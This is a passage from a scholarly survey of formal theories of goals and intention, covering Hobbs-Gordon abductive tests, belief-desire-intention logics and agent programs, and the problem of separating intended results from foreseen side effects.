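These tests support the general method and the idea of a goal predicate, but they provide almost no evidence about the definitions of trying, success, failure and importance. The printed Triangle-COPA rules use `goal` as Hobbs and Gordon do, but none has a predicate for trying, succeeding, failing or being important. One rule for chasing has the English label "Maybe one is trying to rob the other", but its logic contains only a goal of robbing, so the program doesn't distinguish a character that is trying to rob another from one that merely wants to.

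The printed rules also skip the subgoal rule. Gordon's rule goes straight from the goal of attacking to the approach, without including the circle's belief that getting closer would help. This works for the questions in the set, but a program with only this rule couldn't explain why a circle charges at an empty corner where it wrongly believes the little triangle is hiding.

The rules that explain question 83 also lack a `Rexist` marker, so they don't separate real events from merely possible ones. The program assumes an attack as the content of the circle's goal, then uses the same attack to explain the big triangle's anger. This causes no error here because the circle did push the little triangle. But if the circle had only approached with the goal of attacking, the same rules would let the program explain the big triangle's anger by an attack that never happened.

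One reason for these omissions may be that Gordon's program only accepts rules with a list of conditions and a single conclusion. Part of the definition of trying fits this form, but the definition of failure doesn't, because one of its conditions is that *no* instance of the goal occurs. The definition of an upper bound supergoal, which the importance axioms depend on, doesn't fit either, because it has a condition about *every* goal that something serves. Someone would have to rewrite both definitions before the program could use them. This looks feasible for failure, since Shree and colleagues write negation as an ordinary predicate, which lets the program assume that something doesn't happen.

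Their project came closer to using the published theory. They tried to encode every inference a reader would make from a 75-word paragraph in a New York Times article about Uber. The paragraph explains that Uber's drivers are independent, so the company can't compel them to turn up, and that this lack of control can damage a service whose goal is to carry passengers whenever and wherever they want. Shree and colleagues wrote 80 rules and translated the paragraph into logic by hand, because automatic translation made too many mistakes. Their program produced the interpretation they wanted. It also identified "this fundamental problem", at the start of the next paragraph, as the lack of control.

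About a third of the 80 rules were already in Hobbs and Gordon's core theories. Shree and colleagues give two examples, that a part of a part is a part of the whole and that people can draw general conclusions from particular cases. Neither is about goals. The published diagrams include a goal, and a definition of a problem as something bad for a goal, but no attempts, successes or failures. A comment on one rule mentions Uber's failure to control its drivers, but the rule itself means only that Uber *cannot* control them, which could be true even if Uber had never tried.

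Another project used the method to make up stories from picture cards. *Example 7* (2019), a tutorial for Gordon's software, includes rules for eight stories that people invented to connect a baseball player, a heart and a train. In one story, a late train makes someone miss a baseball game, and a rule explains this by a failure in the train's schedule. None of these examples comes closer to representing failure, but this one uses a single predicate with no link to an attempt or a goal. *Example 7* also describes some of its rules as too specific to reuse, and calls one that combines a train with human feelings, frequent distractions and late arrivals "pretty embarrassing".

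Existing methods would be enough to test the missing definitions. A test could give the program pairs of stories with the same outcome, such as one student who succeeds in passing and another who lucks out, and check whether it tells them apart.

### Whether people infer goals or perceive them

In *Goal Ascription for the A-rational*, the philosopher Sam Clarke argues that leading psychological theories treat all recognition of goals as abduction, a process that can in principle draw on anything a person believes. He accepts that people sometimes reason this way. But he thinks they identify some simple goals much as they hear speech sounds, through processes that are fast, hidden from introspection and largely unaffected by what they know.

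Some of his evidence concerns speed. In one experiment, three-month-old babies adjusted their posture within about a tenth of a second of an adult starting to reach down to pick them up. Adults need slightly longer to identify a speech sound, so the babies seem to have no time to see the movement and then reason about it. Experienced tennis players react to the direction of a serve almost as quickly.

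Other evidence is that people infer goals from cues they can't report. A person's wrist speed and grip opening differ depending on whether they are picking up an object to eat it, throw it or give it away. Observers use these differences to tell the goals apart but, according to the experimenters, don't know they are doing so. Clarke spent a lot of time in a café trying to see the differences but couldn't.

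His evidence that the process ignores relevant knowledge comes from an experiment with babies of six to eight months. The babies watched someone repeatedly move a box out of the way to reach an object. The researchers then added a second box. In one version the person moved this box too, and in the other the person's arm bent around the obstacles in a way that no real arm could. The babies looked longer at the first version, which suggests that the extra work surprised them more than the impossible arm. Babies of that age apparently know something about how arms move, but they didn't seem to use that knowledge here.

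Three commentators raised objections. Mitchell Herschbach said the last experiment shows a limitation in babies, and that adults would surely notice the impossible arm. He also noted that many psychologists believe people make complex inferences unconsciously, in which case the hidden cues are weak evidence. Kristin Andrews found the evidence from speed and hidden cues convincing, but didn't think Clarke needed to claim that the process is sealed off from other knowledge. Joulia Smortchkova suggested that a specialised system might itself perform abduction, using a simple rule such as "people take the most efficient route to their goals".

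Clarke replied that adults may use the same limited kinds of information as babies, but in more sophisticated ways. He argued against Smortchkova that the speed still matters, because the brain has to perceive the person and the movement before any separate system can start reasoning about them. This is a good argument against slow, deliberate inference but a weaker one against a system that makes simple inferences as part of perception.

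Smortchkova's suggestion also fits logical abduction better than Clarke's description of abduction does. Gordon's program can draw only on a few hundred rules, not on everything a person believes, and it usually needs to chain back only three steps. In this respect it resembles the specialised systems Clarke describes, even though it works by abduction. Clarke's evidence therefore challenges the idea that people always identify goals by open-ended reasoning, but it doesn't rule out abduction over a small, fixed set of rules.

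The objection does show that the triangle tests left out the step of recognising goals from movement. Their descriptions already contain words such as "chase" and "argue". Two shapes moving in the same direction are a chase only if the one behind is trying to catch the one in front, so whoever wrote "chase" had already recognised a goal. The program then inferred the reasons for it. A machine that started from video would need another way to recognise the goal, and fast, perception-like recognition would be most useful for this step.

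## Intention as commitment in belief-desire-intention models

People want many things they never pursue, so an observer who has worked out that Ann wants to pass logic still doesn't know whether she will be studying next week. Belief-desire-intention (BDI) models deal with this by adding intention to belief and desire. An intention is a desire that the agent has committed to fulfilling, and the commitment normally lasts until the agent has a reason to drop it.

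### Bratman's case for a third attitude

The theory behind these models comes from a 1987 book by the philosopher Michael Bratman. He was arguing against the desire-belief model, a common view that reduces an intention to certain desires and beliefs.

Meyer and colleagues distinguish intentions, which control conduct, from desires, which only can influence it. Their example is a lecturer who is due to speak in Amsterdam tomorrow. If he only desires to give the lecture, the desire may or may not affect what he does. If he intends to give it, he cancels other plans and makes sure his laptop is in his bag.

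Intentions also resist reconsideration. People don't have time to work out the best course of action at every moment, so they decide in advance and keep to the decision. The decision then prompts more planning. The lecturer, for example, has to choose how to get to Amsterdam. Once he has decided to drive, he no longer has a reason to study train timetables.

An intention also screens out incompatible options, so the lecturer can't agree to speak in London at the same hour. But some options remain open even though they conflict with what he currently believes and intends. If he believes he will be at home tomorrow evening only because he has no plans, a dinner invitation conflicts with that belief. Accepting the invitation would change the belief and remove the conflict, so dinner is still an option.

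When a lecturer decides to drive to a talk rather than take the train, his desire to speak and his beliefs about roads and railways may stay the same, but he no longer needs to consult train timetables. This change in what he should think about next is the best evidence that intention is a separate attitude from desire and belief. A defender of the desire-belief model could reply that deciding gives him a new belief, that he will drive, and a desire to stick to his plans. This reply reduces intention to desire and belief only by adding a desire that does the same job as a commitment.

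### Cohen and Levesque's definitions

The most influential formal version of the theory, Cohen and Levesque's *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), nevertheless reduces intention to belief, preference, action and time. In their logic, each possible world is a single line of events running from past to future. Belief works as in other possible-worlds theories. The agent selects preferred worlds from those it considers possible, and it prefers whatever is true in all the selected worlds.

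In the slightly simplified form that Meyer and colleagues give, the definitions are:

```
AGoal φ   =  Pref(F φ) ∧ Bel(¬φ)

PGoal φ   =  AGoal φ ∧ [ AGoal φ  U  ( Bel φ ∨ Bel(G ¬φ) ) ]

Intend φ  =  PGoal φ ∧ Bel( F ∃α Happ(α, φ) )
```

`F` means "eventually", `G` means "always from now on" and `U` means "until". `Happ(α, φ)` means that the agent does α and φ is true afterwards.

Suppose a man is considering a weekend in Paris next spring, and let φ be the proposition that he has made the trip. He has an *achievement goal* if he prefers that φ eventually be true and believes it isn't true yet. This becomes a *persistent goal* if he keeps it until he believes either that he has made the trip or that he never will. He *intends* the trip if he also believes that some action of his will end with φ true. Under these definitions, he need not intend everything he expects to follow from the trip,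 just as someone who intends to see the dentist need not intend the pain.

Under the middle definition, whether the man has a persistent goal depends partly on the future. If he loses interest at Christmas while he still thinks the trip possible, he didn't keep the goal for as long as the definition requires, so he never had a persistent goal and never intended to go. Most people would say that he did intend to go and changed his mind. An observer also can't establish in autumn that the man has an intention without knowing how he will behave in winter.

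Cohen and Levesque partly allow for this with an escape clause, which lets the agent drop a goal when some further condition holds:

```
PGoal φ   =  AGoal φ ∧ [ AGoal φ  U  ( Bel φ ∨ Bel(G ¬φ) ∨ ψ ) ]
```

The usual example is a student who comes back to his dormitory late without a key and plans to climb over the wall. Another student arrives and opens the door. The first student hasn't climbed the wall and still could, but he no longer needs to. Here ψ is the opening of the door. The student's *belief* that the door is open would be a better choice for ψ, since he will keep looking for footholds until he notices.

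The Paris example also needs the escape clause. Meyer and colleagues suppose that the man might give up the trip because his wife wants to go to Spain, or because he is invited to speak at an important conference. Neither reason makes the trip impossible, so without the clause he would have to keep the goal. But the clause's condition, ψ, can be anything. If it includes losing interest, the man can change his mind, but the definition then requires hardly any commitment from him. The logic has no general way to distinguish good reasons for giving up a goal from bad ones.

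### Objections and repairs

Cohen and Levesque choose the preferred worlds from those the agent believes possible, which stops it from pursuing what it thinks can't happen. But this also means that the agent prefers everything it believes, so the simplified definitions can count an expectation as an intention. Before dawn, Ann believes that the sun isn't up and that it will rise, so she counts as preferring that it will. She goes on believing this until she sees the sun, which makes it a persistent goal. She also expects to finish a cup of coffee after sunrise, and because that action ends with the sun up, she counts as intending the sun to rise.

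Sadek proposed the weaker condition that at least one preferred world be among those the agent believes possible. The agent then can't prefer the opposite of what it believes, but it needn't prefer everything it believes. This removes Ann's unwanted intention, but not that of a cold camper who wants the sun to rise and expects to finish his coffee afterwards. The remaining fault is in `Happ(α, φ)`, which means only that φ is true after the action, whether or not the action brought it about. The Hobbs-Gordon axioms avoid this by requiring the agent to believe that the means helps to *cause* the end.

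Sadek and Bretier loosened the last definition further to allow for cooperation. When the man emails a hotel to ask for a room, the clerk makes the booking, so none of the man's own actions ends directly with a room booked. In their version, it is enough that he prefers a future in which he does something and the goal comes about later. This definition covers the hotel booking, but it also counts the camper as intending the sunrise even if he only plans to put on extra socks at midnight.

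They also discussed a much stronger definition, under which the agent wants to do everything it believes would achieve its goal. Herzig and Longin objected that this would commit the man to stealing a car if a rail strike left him no other way to reach Paris. The etcetera literal protects the Hobbs-Gordon subgoal rule from the same objection.

Herzig and Longin, in *C&L intention revisited*, also refined the achievement goal. According to Meyer and colleagues, they argue that an agent can drop a goal as achieved only if it believes that it has achieved it, so the agent should aim at that belief:

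```
AGoal φ   =  Pref( F Bel φ ) ∧ ¬Bel φ
```

Their example is a general who wants another general to receive a message but believes he will never know whether it arrived. He has the achievement goal under the original definition but not under the new one. The change makes it easier to say when an agent may stop pursuing a goal, but people pursue some goals whose outcome they will never learn. Someone who makes a will wants her children to inherit her house, but she doesn't expect to be alive to learn that they have.

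Munindar Singh raised three different objections, which Creel, Menzel and Ioerger, in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, try to answer.

Cohen and Levesque's theory implies that an agent can succeed without doing anything. They assume that no agent keeps a goal forever. An agent may drop a persistent goal only when it believes that it has achieved the goal or that it never can. If it never comes to believe the goal is impossible, it must eventually believe that it has succeeded. If its beliefs about the goal are always true, it has then succeeded, no matter how improbable the goal was and even if the agent did nothing. Creel and colleagues add the assumption that agents don't put off acting forever, so the agent must at some point start on a plan that it expects to work.

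Singh also noticed that, under the theory, an agent couldn't intentionally do the same thing twice in a row. Intending an action meant having the unachieved goal of having just done it, and immediately after the action that goal has already been achieved. Creel and colleagues reply that people intend actions for the sake of outcomes. A lumberjack intends each stroke of the axe to make a deeper cut than the last, so the strokes fulfil different intentions.

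The third objection concerns people with several projects. The original definition required an agent to know all the steps to its goal before taking them, and so to know in advance how the steps of its different plans would fit together. Creel and colleagues therefore distinguish a weak intention, which is a commitment to bring something about, from a strong one, which adds a plan that the agent believes it is now carrying out. In autumn the man has only a weak intention to go to Paris. This distinction fits Bratman's view of plans better, since people usually settle on an end first and fill in the details later. But neither version describes how a plan to go to Paris becomes a plan to catch the seven o'clock train. Meyer and colleagues say this refinement is a central part of Bratman's theory that Cohen and Levesque leave out.

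### Rao and Georgeff's alternative

Rao and Georgeff accept Bratman's claim that intention doesn't reduce to other attitudes. Their logic has separate operators for belief, goal and intention, and each possible world is a tree that branches towards the future. An agent that is uncertain about the facts considers several worlds possible, and the branches within each world represent the choices open to it. For example, a traveller who doesn't know whether there will be a rail strike considers worlds with and without one possible. In a world without a strike, he can choose between a branch where he takes the train and one where he flies.

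For every world the agent believes possible, there must be a goal world containing some or all of its branches, and for every goal world there must be an intention world containing some or all of the goal world's branches. So if the man intends to keep a trip to Paris open as an option, he has this as a goal, and he believes that the option exists. He doesn't have to want everything he believes to be inevitable, such as the sunrise.

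The branches also solve a puzzle that Drew McDermott posed in 1982, about Little Nell, a girl in mortal danger. Her rescuer intends to save her and is confident that he will succeed. He therefore believes that she will be safe, and concludes that he no longer needs to save her. In a model with a single future, it is hard to block this reasoning. In a branching tree, he believes only that she will be safe on the branches where he carries out his plan, and that belief gives him no reason to abandon it.

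Instead of building persistence into the meaning of intention, Rao and Georgeff add it as a separate axiom. There are three versions, which differ only in what allows the agent to stop:

```
Intend(inevitable F φ)  →  inevitable( Intend(inevitable F φ)  U  stop )

blind:          stop  =  Bel φ
single-minded:  stop  =  Bel φ ∨ ¬Bel(optional F φ)
open-minded:    stop  =  Bel φ ∨ ¬Goal(optional F φ)
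```

"Inevitable" means on every branch, and "optional" means on at least one. A blindly committed traveller keeps his intention until he believes he has been to Paris. A single-minded one also gives up if he stops believing he can get there. An open-minded one gives up if getting there is no longer among his goals, so he can change his mind and still have had the intention. An agent can also mix these strategies, for example by being open-minded about ends and single-minded about means.

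A further axiom requires every intention to end eventually, and a blindly committed agent can end one only by believing it has succeeded. Oddly, this means the blindly committed traveller will one day believe he has been to Paris, even if war closes the border for the rest of his life. If all his beliefs are true, he will get there. Rao and Georgeff acknowledge that such theorems hold whether or not the agent acts on its intentions, which is similar to Singh's complaint about Cohen and Levesque. They prove a more useful result for a single-minded agent that performs only intended actions and keeps its beliefs about reaching its goal after each one, as it might in a world without surprises.

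### How BDI programs run

A family of computer programs uses the same ideas. *BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) describes one called OASIS, which was then being tested at Sydney airport with live radar data. It ran up to seventy or eighty software agents at once, including one for each arriving aircraft and others that modelled the wind or worked out the landing order.

An air-traffic program faces a version of Bratman's problem about limited time. If it recalculates the best landing order whenever the wind changes, the wind may change again before it finishes, but if it never recalculates, it may keep an order that no longer works. In OASIS, the agent responsible for the order committed to it single-mindedly, which meant keeping it until the agent believed that all the aircraft had landed, or no longer believed that the next one could arrive on time. Under classical decision theory, the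 agent would recalculate after every change in the wind, even if every aircraft could still meet its landing time.

de Silva, Meneguzzi and Logan, in *BDI Agent Architectures*, a 2020 survey, describe the cycle that such programs repeat:

1. The agent collects new events, such as sensor readings and new goals.
2. It updates its beliefs.
3. It looks in a library of ready-made plans for ones that respond to the events and suit its beliefs, and adopts some of them.
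4. It carries out the next step of a plan it has adopted.

Suppose an aircraft's agent receives the goal of landing at 19:00. The library might contain one plan for when the aircraft is running late, which is to ask the pilot to speed up, and another for when it is early, which is to lengthen the flight path. If the aircraft is early, the agent adopts the second plan as an intention. One step of that plan might be a subgoal, such as finding a clear route. The agent then looks for a plan to achieve the subgoal and stacks it on top of the current plan. It finishes the top plan before returning to the one below.

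The stack lets the agent commit to landing at 19:00 before choosing a route, a refinement that Cohen and Levesque's logic lacks. Programmers can also add plans without rewriting the old ones. When plans of this kind replaced Fortran rules in a simulation of air combat, changing the pilots' tactics took less than a day instead of two months.

### Why the logics and the programs grew apart

A BDI program can't simply prove theorems in a BDI logic. Rao and Georgeff explain that a proof can take unlimited time, and an agent in a changing environment has to act soon. Their practical system therefore stores only simple facts about the present, with no "or" and no "if ... then". It can record that an aircraft is early, but not the belief that a landing at 19:00 is still possible on some future branch. Single-minded commitment depends on that belief, so programmers have to provide for it by other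 means. In some BDI languages, they write a failure condition for each goal, specifying when the agent should drop it as unachievable or irrelevant.

"Goal" also has a different meaning in many of the languages. In the logics, a goal is a state of affairs, which de Silva and colleagues call a declarative goal. In Cohen and Levesque's version, the agent drops the goal once it believes the state has come about. Languages such as Jason and JACK instead use procedural goals, which commit the agent to doing something, and a change of belief generally doesn't cancel them. If the wind shuts a door, an agent with the declarative goal of having it shut will stop, but an agent with the procedural goal of shutting it may still walk over and push.

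In 1995, Rao and Georgeff saw little connection between theory and implementation. Herzig, Lorini and colleagues (2017) reached much the same conclusion in *BDI logics for BDI architectures*. They found that the two lines of work had developed separately and that neither had enriched the other. They added that researchers still had no agreed logic of intention and that few had connected intention with planning or belief revision. They recommended closer links with those fields.

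de Silva and colleagues give a more favourable history, in which new semantics led to new features in the languages and the reverse. Part of the disagreement is probably about what counts as theory. Much of the semantics in their survey consists of rules for how a particular language executes its plans, which is closer to programming than a logic of intention is. There are also some direct links. Meyer and colleagues report that Hindriks and others found an almost perfect match between a programming language called GOAL and Cohen and Levesque's logic, except that GOAL couldn't express persistence. Meyer's own logic, KARO, makes persistence easier to compute by giving the agent explicit actions for making and cancelling commitments. The agent can't cancel a commitment while it still knows that the action is possible and serves one of its goals, and checking this doesn't require a search through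 an infinite future.

The gap between BDI logics and agent programs remained in 2020, when de Silva and colleagues found that most agent languages still didn't support goals written as general formulas of temporal logic, the kind of notation BDI logics use. Since then, attention has moved towards machine learning. Agiollo and Omicini (2025), in *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, count dozens of new systems a year that use learned models, including language models, for one or more parts of the BDI cycle. They worry about a trend they call eliminativism, in which developers who have a capable learned model stop representing beliefs, desires and intentions at all. They favour systems that keep those parts separate, which makes an agent easier to inspect. But this doesn't bring the programs any closer to the logics, because it is harder to prove that an agent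 will obey a commitment axiom if a neural network chooses its plans.

### Comparison with the Hobbs-Gordon axioms

The three logical theories differ most in what they take as basic and in how they treat time:

| | Cohen and Levesque | Rao and Georgeff | Hobbs and Gordon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic notions | belief, preference, action, time | belief, goal, intention, events that succeed or fail | goal, belief, cause, eventuality |
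| Time | one line of events in each world | a branching tree in each world | times attached to eventualities |
| Persistence | part of the definition of intention | a separate axiom, chosen to suit the agent | no rule in the 2010 axioms |
| Conflicting goals | not allowed | not allowed | allowed |

Hobbs and Gordon have no separate basic notion of intention. They treat deciding as adopting a goal, so the same predicate covers Ann's wish to pass and her commitment to studying on Tuesday. This creates a difficulty that Bratman's distinction avoids. If Ann would like to see her friends on Tuesday but has decided to study, the axioms can describe her as having two conflicting goals, but they provide no simple way to state that she has settled the conflict.

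The Hobbs-Gordon axioms are better at explaining why people drop goals that they no longer need. The student at the dormitory wants to climb the wall only as a subgoal of getting inside. Once he believes that he can walk in, he has no need of another way in, so the plan itself supplies the reason that Cohen and Levesque leave to an unspecified condition ψ. But the 2010 axioms don't imply that Ann, who wants to pass today, will want to pass tomorrow. Gordon and Hobbs (2017), in *Goal Management*, later gave the handling of goals a chapter of its own. In the style of the 2010 axioms, a rule for persistence might be:

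```
a has goal e at time t ∧ a doesn't believe that e has happened
∧ a doesn't believe that e is impossible ∧ etc
   →  a still has goal e at the next moment
```

The etcetera literal makes this definition more realistic than Cohen and Levesque's. If Ann loses interest in logic, the literal fails and she gives up the goal, but it is still true that she had it.

The Hobbs-Gordon project covers far more of everyday psychology, including memory and emotion, than Rao and Georgeff's eight basic axioms about three attitudes. But BDI logics can be extended to cover emotion. Meyer and colleagues use KARO to define when an agent becomes sad: it carries out the first part of a plan and finds that the expected result hasn't occurred, while it is still committed to the rest. This recognisable kind of sadness depends on commitment, so it would be harder to define in Hobbs and Gordon's 2010 axioms.

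These differences largely follow from the purposes of the theories. Rao and Georgeff want designers to choose the type of agent that suits a task, so it makes sense that they offer three kinds of commitment and forbid conflicting goals. Hobbs and Gordon have to allow conflicting goals because people attribute them to each other. The two purposes sometimes overlap. Cohen and Levesque present their principles both as specifications for artificial agents and as an approximate theory of human action, and Gordon lists a cognitive architecture among the results of the commonsense psychology project. Bratman, however, conjectures that the best account of when a designed planner should stick to its intentions may differ from the best account for reflective human beings.

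### What one action reveals

Suppose a man buys a train ticket to Paris. With the Hobbs-Gordon axioms and weighted abduction, a program can infer that he bought it because he wanted to travel there, either to see the city or perhaps to visit a friend. If the program settles on the visit to a friend, it can also infer that he is trying to visit her and will have failed if he never does. But the axioms don't support the inference that he will still want to go next week.

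An observer can deduce almost nothing about the stranger's goals from Rao and Georgeff's axioms. One of them states that an agent who intends to perform a simple action now will do it, but the logic also lets agents do things they don't intend. The observer can therefore deduce from the purchase alone only that the stranger believes he has done something. The observer can infer more from what the stranger doesn't do. If he walks past the ticket machine, the axiom implies that he didn't intend to use it at that moment. Meyer and colleagues consider the axiom too strict, because an agent might reasonably postpone what it intends, and a human observer would allow for that. Cohen and Levesque's definitions are no easier to apply to a single purchase, because whether the stranger has a persistent goal depends on what he does later.

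The BDI logics become useful once the observer has assumed an intention by some other means, such as abduction. If the stranger intends to spend the weekend in Paris, he will probably turn down a party in London on the same dates and look for a hotel. The observer can test the original guess by checking these predictions. The Hobbs-Gordon axioms are less useful for such tests without a rule for persistence.

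An observer can't tell from the purchase what kind of commitment he has, because all three kinds of traveller buy the same ticket. They behave differently only when something changes. If a strike stops every train, the single-minded traveller will look for a coach and go home only when he thinks he can't reach Paris. If his friend leaves Paris for the weekend, the open-minded traveller may go home even though the trains are running.

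## Telling intended results from foreseen side effects

A man who goes to the dentist to have a tooth filled may know that it will hurt. He foresees the pain but doesn't intend it. Logicians call the difficulty of capturing this distinction the side-effect problem.

A software assistant that mistakes the foreseen pain of a filling for one of the patient's goals has a reason to book a dentist who doesn't use anaesthetic. If the filling then turned out to be painless, the Hobbs-Gordon definitions would imply that the patient had tried to be in pain and failed.

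Ignoring consequences would be no better, because a person who intends an end normally also intends the means. Beddor and Goldstein, in *A Question-Sensitive Theory of Intention*, illustrate both requirements with the example of Carol, who intends to get drunk and knows that she will have a hangover. If she thinks she can't get drunk without buying alcohol, it would be irrational of her not to intend to buy it. But she can rationally get drunk without intending the hangover.

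### How the pain returns in Cohen and Levesque's logic

Cohen and Levesque wanted their logic to let agents avoid intending everything they foresee. Meyer and colleagues give the principle that the logic blocks:

```
Bel(φ → ψ)  →  (Intend φ → Intend ψ)
```

Let φ be "the patient's tooth has just been filled" and ψ be "he is in pain". Under the principle, a patient who intends φ would also intend ψ. Worse, he would intend everything, including that his tooth not be filled. To intend φ, he must believe that φ isn't true yet. In this logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true, so he also believes that φ implies every statement.

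Blocking such a hopeless principle solves only a small part of the side-effect problem. The patient actually believes something stronger, that he is in pain *whenever* his tooth has just been filled. He can still avoid intending the pain in two ways. If his tooth already aches, he believes he is in pain now, so pain isn't something he has yet to achieve. Or he may learn before the appointment that the dentist will numb his jaw. He then stops expecting pain and no longer has it as a goal, although he has neither felt it nor come to think it impossible. A persistent goal can't end that way, so the pain was never a persistent goal.

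The hard case is a patient who has no toothache, expects the pain right up to the appointment, and gets his filling. Under the simplified definitions that Meyer and colleagues give, he intends the pain, for much the same reason that Ann counted as intending the sunrise:

1. His tooth gets filled in every world he prefers, and he believes that a filling always hurts. So he is in pain at some point in each of those worlds.
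2. He believes that he isn't in pain yet, which makes pain an achievement goal.
3. Both of these remain true until the filling, when he believes that he is in pain. Pain is therefore a persistent goal.
4. He believes that something he does, such as sitting still for the dentist, will end with his tooth filled and so with him in pain. That completes the definition of intending it.

The escape clause in the original definition doesn't help, because a patient who never uses it still has the goal.

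As with the trip to Paris, whether a patient intended the pain also depends on what happens later. If two patients have the same attitudes in the waiting room and a nurse then tells one of them about the anaesthetic, only the patient who wasn't told ever intended the pain.

Meyer and colleagues also describe a logic by Su and others that guarantees freedom from side effects by changing how preference works. The drawback is that preferring two things together no longer implies preferring each of them. A patient could prefer to have his tooth filled and his teeth cleaned without preferring to have his tooth filled, which is hard to make sense of.

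### Intentions as answers to a question

Beddor and Goldstein keep the possible worlds but add a second condition. They start from the idea that someone who forms an intention is answering the question "What should I do?" The possible answers make up the person's *decision problem*, a set of options that exclude one another. For the patient it might be:

```
book and get the filling       book and skip the filling
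don't book, get the filling    don't book, skip the filling
```

He intends something only if it is true in every world that fits his intentions and it corresponds to one of these options or to a choice among several. "He books" corresponds to a choice between the top two, so he can intend it. "He is in pain" doesn't correspond to any option or combination of options, as long as the worlds considered include some where a filling doesn't hurt.

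A further rule says that if a person is considering an end and believes that some action is necessary for it, the decision problem must include that action too. Beddor and Goldstein give a practical reason for not extending this rule to effects. People can consider only so much at once, and thinking about whether to book an appointment makes the patient more likely to get his filling, while thinking about whether to be in pain doesn't.

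The same approach explains why people don't intend what they can't control. Police officers may intend to arrest whoever committed a murder, and arresting that person implies that there was a murder. But they don't intend for the murder to have happened, because none of their options affects whether it did.

The theory has difficulty when someone does think about the side effect. Beddor and Goldstein describe a "reflective carouser" who considers the hangover, hesitates, and drinks anyway. If her options are "drink and have a hangover" and "do neither", the theory implies that she intends the hangover, which seems wrong. Rozeboom's *Side Effects and the Structure of Deliberation* discusses the same puzzle and rejects the principle that people intend whatever they decide on. The puzzle matters in ethics because the doctrine of double effect permits some harms only if the agent doesn't intend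 them. If people intended every harm they considered, only those who hadn't thought properly about a harm could satisfy the doctrine.

Beddor and Goldstein suggest filtering the options so that the decision problem includes only acts that the person believes will help to cause what she wants overall. Buying and drinking pass this test, but the hangover doesn't. They offer the filter only as one possible account, but it gives the right answer. The filter separates means from side effects mainly by what the person believes about causes.

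### Different descriptions of the same outcome

Khaitovich and Özgün (2025) argue in *Hyperintensional Intention* that this theory still attributes too many intentions. Their objection concerns propositions that are true in exactly the same worlds.

In one example, a patient will certainly lose his teeth without treatment, and treatment reduces the chance to 50%. When he agrees to treatment, he intends to have a 50% chance of saving his teeth but not a 50% chance of losing them, though he knows the two are equivalent. In another example, a citizen intends to pay her taxes. She knows that her taxes are paid exactly when the monarch spends them on official ceremonies, but she needn't intend to fund any ceremonies.

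Beddor and Goldstein's theory can't separate such pairs, at least when both statements are simple, because it identifies a statement's subject matter with a division of the possible worlds. Two simple statements that are true in the same worlds divide them in the same way. A similar problem arises for the dentist's patient, who believes that he will be in pain if and only if he gets the filling. Beddor and Goldstein allow the decision problem to cover only the worlds he believes possible, and within those worlds the theory can't distinguish "he gets the filling" from "he is in pain".

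Khaitovich and Özgün therefore treat decision problems as basic objects, with no worlds inside them. A separate function lists the problems that each proposition helps to solve:

```
Intend φ  =  φ is true in every world that fits the agent's intentions
             ∧ φ helps to solve the problem the agent is working on
```

The citizen's problem is how to avoid trouble with the law. The list of solutions can include "my taxes are paid" without including "my taxes fund ceremonies." A logic that separates equivalent propositions in this way is called *hyperintensional*. This logic still requires people to intend the known consequences of their intentions when those consequences also help solve the problem.

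Their explanation is less convincing than their examples. They say that the citizen controls whether she pays but not how the monarch spends the money. Yet she could keep her own money out of the ceremonies by refusing to pay, so she has as much control over whether she helps fund them as over whether she pays. It seems more accurate to say that the ceremonies are not part of her reason for paying. The logic can represent this difference, but someone has to specify which propositions solve which problems, and that is what an observer needs to find out.

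### Wanting passes from effects to causes

The subgoal rule from Hobbs and Gordon avoids the problem because it passes wanting from effects to causes. Here an arrow means "causes":

```
seeing the dentist → filled tooth → chewing in comfort
seeing the dentist → pain
```

The patient wants to chew in comfort, so he normally wants the filling, and so he normally wants to see the dentist. The rule would imply that he wants the pain only if he believed the pain would cause something else he wants, and he doesn't. The result could be different if the pain were useful. When a dentist taps each tooth to find the damaged one, a patient who wants her to find it may well want one of the taps to hurt.

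The rule also handles the taxpayer case correctly. Paying the tax and funding the ceremonies are different eventualities, even though they always occur together. She doesn't believe the ceremonies cause her tax to be paid, so wanting to pay doesn't make her want the ceremonies.

This protects a program that plans more than one that observes. An observing program reasons backwards from the visit, and a patient who wants pain and believes the dentist will cause it satisfies the rule's conditions as well as one who wants a filling. The program rejects wanting pain as the explanation only because its other knowledge makes it improbable. If it assigns a prior probability of 0.01 to wanting a filling and 0.000001 to wanting pain, it will find the filling a far more likely explanation.

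Other cases are harder. Beddor and Goldstein discuss a bomber who attacks a munitions factory, knowing and regretting that the bombs will kill all the civilians nearby. A terrorist might drop the same bombs in order to kill the civilians. In a war where both kinds of attack are common, the two intentions may have similar prior probabilities, and the flights look the same. The pilots would act differently if someone evacuated the civilians beforehand, since only the one targeting the factory would still have a reason to fly.

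### What the agent would have done otherwise

Definitions of intention based on causal models provide a test for whether a result was intended or only foreseen. A causal model consists of variables, such as whether a tooth is filled, and equations that determine how each variable depends on others. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) adds probabilities and utilities to such a model. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action not affected that outcome.

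Suppose that the filling is worth 10 to the patient, the pain costs him 3 and the trip costs him 1:

```
goes to the dentist                    10 − 3 − 1  =   6
stays at home                                          0
stays at home, tooth filled anyway                    10
stays at home, in pain anyway                         −3
```

If a dental patient's tooth were going to be filled anyway, he would do better to stay at home, so he intends to affect whether it is filled. If he were going to be in pain anyway, he would still go to the dentist, so he doesn't intend to affect the pain.

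The full definition is more complicated because people often act for several reasons. In one example, Louis plants a bomb because he wants both Rufus and Sibella dead. If Rufus were sure to die of a heart attack, Louis would still plant it to kill Sibella, and if Sibella were sure to die, he would still plant it to kill Rufus. The definition therefore uses a smallest set of outcomes that would remove his reason to act if they were all guaranteed in advance, and in this case the set contains both deaths.

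A second step picks out the result the agent hopes for. A surgeon who performs a dangerous operation on a patient with lung cancer intends to affect whether the patient lives. The surgeon doesn't intend the patient's death, even if it happens, because an agent intends only the best of the results it thinks possible.

Which results count as intended under this definition depends on the variables the modeller chooses. In one version of the trolley problem, an agent diverts a runaway trolley onto a loop of track, where hitting one man will stop it before it kills five others. If the model has separate variables for hitting the man and for his death, the agent intends to hit him but not to kill him. If the model has only a variable for his death, the agent intends the death.

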